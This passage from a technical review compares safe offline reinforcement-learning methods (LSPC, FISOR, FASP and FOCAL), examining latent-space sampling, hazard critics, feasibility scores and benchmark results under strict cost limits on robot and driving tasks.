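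These results depend heavily on the cost limit. LSPC's training does not use the limit, so we can rescale its average cost, like that of cloning, to any other limit. At the stricter limits of 5 and 10, LSPC-O's average costs would be about 1.0 on MetaDrive, 0.7 on Bullet-Safety-Gym and 0.9 on Safety-Gymnasium, and it would exceed the limit on 13 of the 28 tasks. Keswani and colleagues' rerun at these limits, on 26 tasks, gave averages of 1.22, 0.32 and 1.29.

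Koirala and colleagues also tested trained policies on other MetaDrive road layouts and traffic densities without retraining. A policy trained on hard roads with dense traffic got higher reward on easier roads than on its own task. One trained on easy roads with sparse traffic got lower reward elsewhere, with a larger drop on medium roads than on hard ones. Both policies stayed within all the cost limits over 20 test episodes per setting.

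### Whether a narrower range is safer

Koirala and colleagues state that restricting the latent to the centre of the prior makes the policy safer. They tested this directly on the MetaDrive task with easy roads and sparse traffic. As they widened the latent's allowed range, LSPC-O's reward rose relative to LSPC-S and the CVAE policy, but so did its cost. Some of the resulting policies were safe only under the looser limits.

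They did a similar test with the roles reversed, on a running robot with a speed limit. The CVAE was weighted towards high reward, and the second encoder was trained to find low-cost actions. With a narrow range, the encoder was less able to reduce the cost. Widening the range lowered both the cost and the reward, so the narrower range was less safe here. This fits the obstacle example, where a narrow range favours whatever actions the weighted CVAE has made common, so it favours safe actions only if the weights do.

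Two other experiments varied the weights, through λ, and the critic, through ξ. With λ at 1, 2 or 4, LSPC-S stayed safe on two Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks and generally earned more reward at lower values. LSPC-O also earned more with a lower λ, but its cost rose, potentially to unsafe levels. Lowering ξ from 0.7 to 0.5, which makes the critic's loss symmetric, again left LSPC-S safe and earning more, while LSPC-O's cost rose. This may be because LSPC-S draws at random from a narrow range and seldom finds the unsafe actions that weaker weighting leaves in the decoder, whereas LSPC-O's search for reward leads to them. Koirala and colleagues acknowledge that LSPC-O can exploit errors in the decoder.

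Nevertheless, LSPC-S had a higher cost than LSPC-O on eight of the 28 tasks. The clearest case is a walking robot with a speed limit, where LSPC-S had a cost of 1.28 and a reward of 0.56, while LSPC-O had a cost of 0.02 and a reward of 0.76. Both used a range of 0.25, so the difference came from how they chose latents within it. Drawing a new latent at every step may have made the robot's movements inconsistent, but the results do not show whether this was the cause.

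The latent's geometry gives another reason for doubt. Draws from the prior almost never land near the centre, although the prior's density is highest there and Koirala and colleagues describe it as a high-probability region. The latent has 32 dimensions, and all of them fall within ±0.25 less than once in 10²² draws. A typical draw lies about 5.7 from the centre, while the corners of the ±0.25 box are only 1.4 away. If the decoder uses many dimensions, it has had almost no training inside the box. If it uses only one or two, the problem largely disappears, because a single coordinate falls within ±0.25 in about 20% of draws.

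A rare action may also lie at the centre of the latent space. If the remaining 0.55% of shortcuts lay in a thin band around z = 0, keeping only the draws within ±0.25 would raise their share to 2.8%, and LSPC-O might learn to choose z from that band and take the closed lane every time.

Keswani and colleagues tested narrower sampling in their own CVAE method, FOCAL, which also uses critics to choose among 16 decoded candidates. For a running drone, reducing the latent's standard deviation from 1.0 to 0.5 and then to 0.1 raised the normalised cost from 0.80 to 1.26 and then to 1.33. For a car driving to a goal, the cost fell from 1.63 to 1.36 and then rose to 1.43. On the two other tasks, the cost was zero at all three settings. FOCAL trains its CVAE differently, so this is only indirect evidence about LSPC. The drone's cost may have risen because narrower sampling makes the candidates more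 alike, which leaves fewer safe alternatives.

Choosing the width also requires information that an offline learner may not have. Koirala and colleagues widened LSPC-O's range to 0.6 on all but one of the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, to earn more reward where costs were comfortably low. On a physical robot, checking that costs are low enough for this would mean running the policy and counting its violations.

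## FASP and FOCAL: using estimates of which states can still be kept safe

LSPC's cost critic estimates how much cost an action leads to on average. Three related methods, FISOR, FASP and FOCAL, also estimate whether a later violation can be avoided. A state is feasible if some policy can satisfy the constraint at every later step, and infeasible otherwise. In the braking example, the car needs 25 metres to stop, so its state is feasible 30 metres from the obstacle and infeasible at 20 metres.

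### The hazard critic

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced FISOR, a method that estimates feasibility from offline data. The estimate is based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the part of control theory concerned with which states allow a system to stay safe. Let h(s) be positive in a state that violates the constraint, and zero or negative elsewhere. The hazard value V_h(s) is the largest value of h reached from s onward under the policy that minimizes this maximum, so a state is feasible if V_h(s) ≤ 0. The hazard critic Q_h(s, a) estimates the same quantity when the first action is a.

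The hazard value takes a maximum instead of a sum, so it is the same for a policy that speeds once as for one that speeds equally badly fifty times. Zheng and colleagues also preferred it because it leaves more room for estimation error. Costs are never negative, so the correct cost estimate for a perfectly safe state is 0, and a small error makes the state look unsafe. A hazard value can be well below its threshold. When they replaced FISOR's hazard critic with a cost critic on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, the average reward fell from 0.39 to −0.03 and the average normalised cost rose from 0.10 to 1.12.

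The critic learns from recorded transitions with the update

Q_h(s, a) ← (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max(h(s), V_h(s′))

Keswani and colleagues use the same critic in FOCAL. They set h to −1 where the recorded cost is zero and to 25 where it is positive. If a violation is certain in k steps, the hazard value is then 26γᵏ − 1. With γ = 0.99, this is positive up to 324 steps before the violation. If h were 1 in unsafe states, it would be positive only up to 68 steps before.

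The hazard critic estimates the hazard at the worst step of an episode. Because it is trained with squared error, it averages over random next states rather than taking the worst one, so an action counts as safe if its chance of causing a violation at the next step is below about 3.9%.

V_h should reflect the safest available action, but searching all actions would bring back extrapolation error and underestimate the danger. Zheng and colleagues instead reversed IQL's asymmetric loss. An error has weight 0.9 when V_h is above the recorded action's hazard and 0.1 when it is below, which pulls V_h towards the hazards of the safer recorded actions.

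The result still depends on how common those actions are. In the obstacle example, suppose that entering the closed lane is a violation, so the detour has a hazard of −1 and the shortcut has a hazard of about 24.7. The state is feasible because the detour is available. If shortcuts make up 10% of the records, V_h settles at −0.69, which correctly classifies the state as feasible. At 90%, V_h settles at 11.9, which wrongly classifies it as infeasible. The classification changes at about 27%. The weight would have to rise from 0.9 to about 0.996 to classify the state correctly with 90% shortcuts.

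### FISOR: one objective for each kind of state

FISOR imitates the dataset with weights that depend on feasibility. In a feasible state, recorded actions with a positive hazard get zero weight, and the weights of the others grow exponentially with their reward advantage. In an infeasible state, the weights depend on hazard instead of reward, and are higher for actions with a low hazard. A diffusion model learns the weighted distribution. At run time, FISOR samples 16 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated hazard.

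On six Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a simulated car, giving no weight to records from infeasible states raised the average normalised cost from 0.53 to 4.09, because the policy no longer learned how to recover. This supports the argument against deleting unsafe trajectories. Replacing the diffusion model with a single Gaussian raised the cost to 2.27.

### FASP: generating unsafe examples

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) presents FASP, which uses a CVAE to generate unsafe and unfamiliar examples to train the critics. A separate Gaussian policy, not the CVAE, chooses the actions.

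Tao and colleagues first give each recorded step a feasibility score, the largest discounted cost within the next H steps of its trajectory:

F = max γᵗ cₜ, over 0 ≤ t < H

With their discount factor of 0.95 and threshold of 0.5, a step counts as unsafe if a violation of cost 1 follows within 13 steps.

FASP's score depends on what the recorded driver did next. If a driver could have braked in time but kept going and crashed, the score marks the state as dangerous even though it was feasible. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, explain that a safety estimate built only from recorded actions describes the behaviour policy and usually makes the set of safe states look too small. The score therefore gives an early warning of danger but doesn't show whether any policy could avoid harm.

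The CVAE receives this score and a cost budget, which is the cost still to come in the recorded trajectory. FASP's decoder takes a latent, a budget and a score, and outputs a state and an action together, whereas the decoders in BCQ and LSPC are conditioned on the state and output only an action.

The CVAE trains on the ELBO as usual, while a classifier learns to use the state, action and budget to predict whether the score exceeds 0.5. The classifier also trains on the CVAE's reconstructions, each with the label of its original record. Tao and colleagues justify this by assuming that similar actions in similar states lead to similar numbers of violations. That assumption is weakest at the edge of the feasible region, where a difference of one metre can determine whether a car stops in time.

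After this stage, the CVAE generates two kinds of example:

- For unsafe pairs, the decoder receives budgets and scores from the dataset, and FASP keeps the pairs that the classifier marks as unsafe.
- For out-of-distribution pairs, it receives a budget and a score just outside the dataset's range. FASP encodes and decodes the result again and keeps it if the reconstruction error is high.

Training then pushes the cost critic's average estimate for the generated pairs above one threshold and the reward critic's average below another. Tao and colleagues derive a reward threshold low enough for every safe action to rank above every unsafe one. But training constrains only the average over the generated pairs, so an individual unsafe action can keep a high estimate. The policy maximises reward under a Lagrangian cost penalty.

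On nine DSRL tasks, FASP had an average reward of 0.72 and an average normalised cost below 0.1, and it stayed within the limit on every task. FISOR's averages in the same table were 0.48 and about 0.26, but nearly all of that cost comes from one task, in which a four-legged robot runs. Tao and colleagues list a cost of 2.31 for FISOR on that task, while Zheng and colleagues had measured 0.03. Seven of the nine results that Tao and colleagues list for cloning safe trajectories match those in Koirala and colleagues' table, which averages over looser limits. Tao and colleagues' table is therefore weak evidence of how FASP would compare with FISOR or FOCAL at the strict limits.

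Tao and colleagues also varied the score's threshold, which sets how far ahead the warning reaches. The table gives reward and normalised cost.

| Threshold | Car driving in circles | Point robot reaching goals | Four-legged robot with speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.03 / 2.40 | 0.97 / 4.50 | 1.21 / 2.66 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.83 / 1.13 | 0.89 / 1.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.02 | 0.86 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.07 |
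| 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.00 | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.41 / 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

The first threshold gives about one step of warning and was unsafe on all three tasks. The last gives about 45 steps by the discount formula, although the published table gives 32, and the four-legged robot lost all its reward under it. A threshold of 0.75 was best for the car and 0.50 for the other two, so choosing a good threshold would require tests in the environment.

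These experiments do not show how much the CVAE contributes. Tao and colleagues tried to measure the importance of detecting out-of-distribution data by shrinking the dataset rather than removing the detector. FASP stayed within the limit on three MetaDrive tasks with a quarter of the data.

### FOCAL: a decoder trained by two critics

In FOCAL, the CVAE's decoder produces the actions again. The reward critic comes from IQL and the hazard critic from the update above, and both train alone for the first 100,000 of a million steps. The CVAE then trains on a loss that depends on whether the recorded state is feasible:

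feasible: ‖a − â‖² − λ_r Q_r(s, â)

infeasible: ‖a − â‖² + λ_h Q_h(s, â)

Here â is the decoder's reconstruction of the recorded action a. Both cases also include the usual KL term, with weight 0.5. To set λ_r and λ_h, Keswani and colleagues divide 2.5 by the average size of the corresponding critic's estimates in the batch. Each record trains the decoder with only one critic, so no weight is needed to balance reward against safety. PLAS also follows a critic's gradient through the decoder, but it freezes the decoder and changes only the latent policy, whereas FOCAL changes the encoder and decoder.

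FOCAL leaves out two kinds of record. The first is a hazardous action in a feasible state. In the obstacle example with 10% shortcuts, this removes the shortcuts, so the CVAE learns only the detour.

The second case is a safe action in a state judged infeasible. This is a contradiction, since a state with a safe action is feasible. Keswani and colleagues attribute it to approximation error in the critics. On the one task they measured, such records made up less than 5% of each batch, and keeping them made little difference.

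The asymmetric loss can produce the same contradiction without any approximation error. With 90% shortcuts, V_h is 11.9, so FOCAL discards every detour and trains the CVAE on the shortcuts alone. The hazard term is meant to make these actions safer, but the obstacle lies between the shortcut and the detour, so following the gradient may not lead to the detour. The same error would do less harm in FISOR, because its weights in infeasible states still favour the detour. The effect may be weaker in real datasets, where many neighbouring states influence each other, but the example shows how a common unsafe action can cause a rare safe one to be dropped from the training data.

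### Choosing among decoded actions

To act, FOCAL draws 16 latents from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

σ_z(s) = −V_h(s), limited to between 0.1 and 1

The spread is therefore widest where the estimated hazard is lowest. FOCAL decodes the latents into candidates, discards those with a positive estimated hazard, and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If none remains, it takes the candidate with the lowest estimated hazard.

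FOCAL removes hazardous candidates before comparing rewards, whereas in BCQ each extra candidate is another chance for an unsafe action to get the highest reward estimate. On five tasks, FOCAL's costs stayed within the limit with 1, 4, 16 or 64 candidates. On Hopper, going from one candidate to 16 raised the reward from 0.50 to 0.83 and cut the cost from 0.40 to zero. Since even a single candidate kept costs within the limit, the filter cannot be the only source of FOCAL's safety.

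Keswani and colleagues tested the adaptive spread against the three fixed spreads mentioned earlier, using the same filter. The table gives normalised cost, with reward in brackets.

| Latent spread | DroneRun | CarGoal1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 (0.56) | 1.63 (0.62) |
| 0.5 | 1.26 (0.56) | 1.36 (0.62) |
| 0.1 | 1.33 (0.58) | 1.43 (0.59) |
| Adaptive | 0.58 (0.58) | 0.80 (0.61) |

Narrower fixed spreads were not reliably safer. The adaptive spread did better than any of them, and it also earned slightly more reward on the two tasks where every version had zero cost. But its cost on DroneRun, where a drone flies forward, had a standard deviation of 0.38 across training runs, so the improvement from 0.80 to 0.58 could be due to chance. The improvement on CarGoal1, where a car drives to a goal, is more convincing.

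The settings labelled "1.0" and "0.5" differ less than their labels suggest, because FOCAL also clips every latent coordinate to ±0.5, as the LSPC code does. With 32 latent dimensions, a typical clipped draw lies about 2.4 from the centre at a spread of 1.0, 2.0 at 0.5 and 0.6 at 0.1. A typical unclipped draw from the prior lies about 5.7 from the centre, so the experiment never tested the full prior.

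It is also unclear what the adaptive spread responds to. Since h is either −1 or 25, a state's exact hazard, without discounting or randomness, could only be −1 or 25, so the spread would always be 1 or 0.1. Values in between come from discounting, chance, critic errors and the mixture of recorded actions. In the obstacle example, the spread is 0.69 because one driver in ten took the closed lane, although the detour is safe. The spread took intermediate values in 50% of the states visited on Hopper and 39% on DroneRun.

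### What FOCAL's bounds cover

Keswani and colleagues bound how far training can move an action from the recorded one. In a feasible state, the loss is stationary where its gradient with respect to â is zero, which gives

â = a + (λ_r / 2) ∇Q_r(s, â)

In a feasible state, if the slope of the reward critic never exceeds L_r, the target lies within λ_r L_r / 2 of the recorded action. If the slope of the hazard critic also never exceeds L_h, the target's estimated hazard is at most λ_r L_r L_h / 2. This bound is above zero, so even the training target may be unsafe by the hazard critic's estimate. In an infeasible state, the target lies within λ_h L_h / 2 of the recorded action, with no bound on the resulting hazard.

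Whether these limits are tight depends on the critics. Suppose the reward critic's estimate wrongly rises linearly from 5 at the detour to 9 at the obstacle. With an average estimate of 5, λ_r is 0.5. Reconstructing a detour as a steering value of 0 adds 0.64 to the squared error, but the higher estimate lowers the loss by 2. Training therefore moves the decoder towards the collision, which is well within the bound of 1.25. IQL keeps unrecorded actions out of the critic's training targets, but FOCAL then uses the critic's slope at such actions. Only the hazard critic could reject the collision at run time.

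Keswani and colleagues state that the bounds do not apply to actions decoded at test time. In training, each latent comes from the encoder, which takes the recorded action as input. At test time, the latent comes from the narrowed prior, and the proof does not limit how far the decoded action can be from the data.

The proof that errors inflate exponential weights, mentioned for LSPC, also covers the variance of training updates. With weights exp(A/τ) and advantage errors of standard deviation σ, this variance grows exponentially with σ²/τ², so doubling σ from τ to 2τ multiplies it by about 630. The corresponding bound for FOCAL grows in proportion to σ², so the same doubling raises it fourfold. However, FOCAL's bound also includes an encoder term that Keswani and colleagues do not bound, and the comparison assumes uncapped weights. In an experiment on two tasks, a version of FOCAL with capped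 weights exceeded the cost limit at several points in training, while the gradient version stayed below it.

### Results at strict cost limits

The earlier results for cloning and CPQ come from Keswani and colleagues' comparison on 26 DSRL tasks, which also covers LSPC, FISOR and FOCAL. The comparison uses a cost limit of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two suites, with three training runs (seeds) per task.

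| Method | Safety-Gymnasium cost | Reward | Bullet-Safety-Gym cost | Reward | MetaDrive cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 1.29 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 1.22 | 0.59 |
| FISOR | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| FOCAL | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

FISOR and FOCAL stayed within the cost limit on every task, while LSPC exceeded it on 11. FOCAL earned more reward than FISOR on 14 of the 17 tasks in the first two suites. On MetaDrive, the two methods earned about the same reward on average, but FOCAL's cost was nearly three times as high, so FISOR was the better method there.

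FISOR's figures match those published by Zheng and colleagues to two decimals on all 24 tasks that the two papers share, so they probably come from the earlier paper rather than a new run.

A trained policy can exceed the limit even when the average across runs meets it. On CarGoal2, a harder version of the car task, FOCAL's mean cost was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10 over three runs. Costs cannot be negative, so two runs must have been close to zero and one near 1.9, almost twice the limit. On four MetaDrive tasks, the mean was between 0.86 and 0.94, which leaves little margin.

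LSPC's published costs were lower partly because they are averages over looser limits. The same cost looks about 3.4 times smaller when averaged over limits of 10, 20 and 40 than under a single limit of 5. FISOR's policy does not depend on the limit, and its results differ by the same ratio between papers. Its DroneRun cost is 0.16 in Koirala and colleagues' table and 0.55 in Zheng and colleagues' own.

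| Suite | LSPC as published, same tasks | Rescaled to the strict limit | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.23 | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| MetaDrive | 0.29 | 0.99 | 1.22 |

The limits account for about three quarters of the increase on MetaDrive and half of it on Safety-Gymnasium. On Bullet-Safety-Gym, the rerun had a lower cost than the rescaled figure. LSPC's reward also fell from 0.72 to 0.59 on MetaDrive, although rewards do not depend on the limit. The rest of the gap must come from differences between training runs or set-ups, which can be large on single tasks. The rerun gave a cost of 2.06 for a running car, compared with a rescaled cost of 0.45, and 0.00 for a drone flying in circles, compared with 2.06.

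FOCAL's clearest advantage over FISOR is speed. On a walking task, 1,000 steps took 1.43 seconds with FOCAL and about 18 seconds with FISOR, including simulation time. A robot that needs a new action 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds for each, so FISOR, at about 18 milliseconds per step, would barely keep up even on the data-centre GPU that Keswani and colleagues used.

### When the hazard critic is wrong

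FOCAL's filter depends on the accuracy of its hazard critic. In Appendix B.4, Keswani and colleagues compared the critic's classification of each executed action with what happened in the rest of the episode. They counted a step as unsafe if a violation occurred at that step or later.

| Task | Unsafe steps judged feasible | Safe steps judged infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| DroneRun | 25.7% | 32.4% |
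| CarCircle | 12.5% | 21.9% |
| AntCircle | 22.1% | 31.2% |

On two other tasks no violation occurred, so the first rate is undefined. The rates describe actions FOCAL had already chosen from 16 candidates. They do not isolate the critic's errors, because an action may have been safe when taken and the policy may have made its mistake later.

The published rates imply that about 16% of all steps on CarCircle preceded a violation, but the main results list an average cost of 0.00 for that task. FOCAL's safety on the task evidently varied between evaluations.

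The hazard critic also needs examples of violations to learn from. Keswani and colleagues retrained FOCAL on three tasks using only the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost. It stayed within the limit on all three, but its reward fell from 0.83 to 0.27 on Hopper and from 0.81 to 0.46 for a four-legged robot. Even these trajectories contained some violations, because fewer than 3% of the trajectories in the original datasets had none, which was too few to train on. FOCAL therefore hasn't been tested without any unsafe examples.
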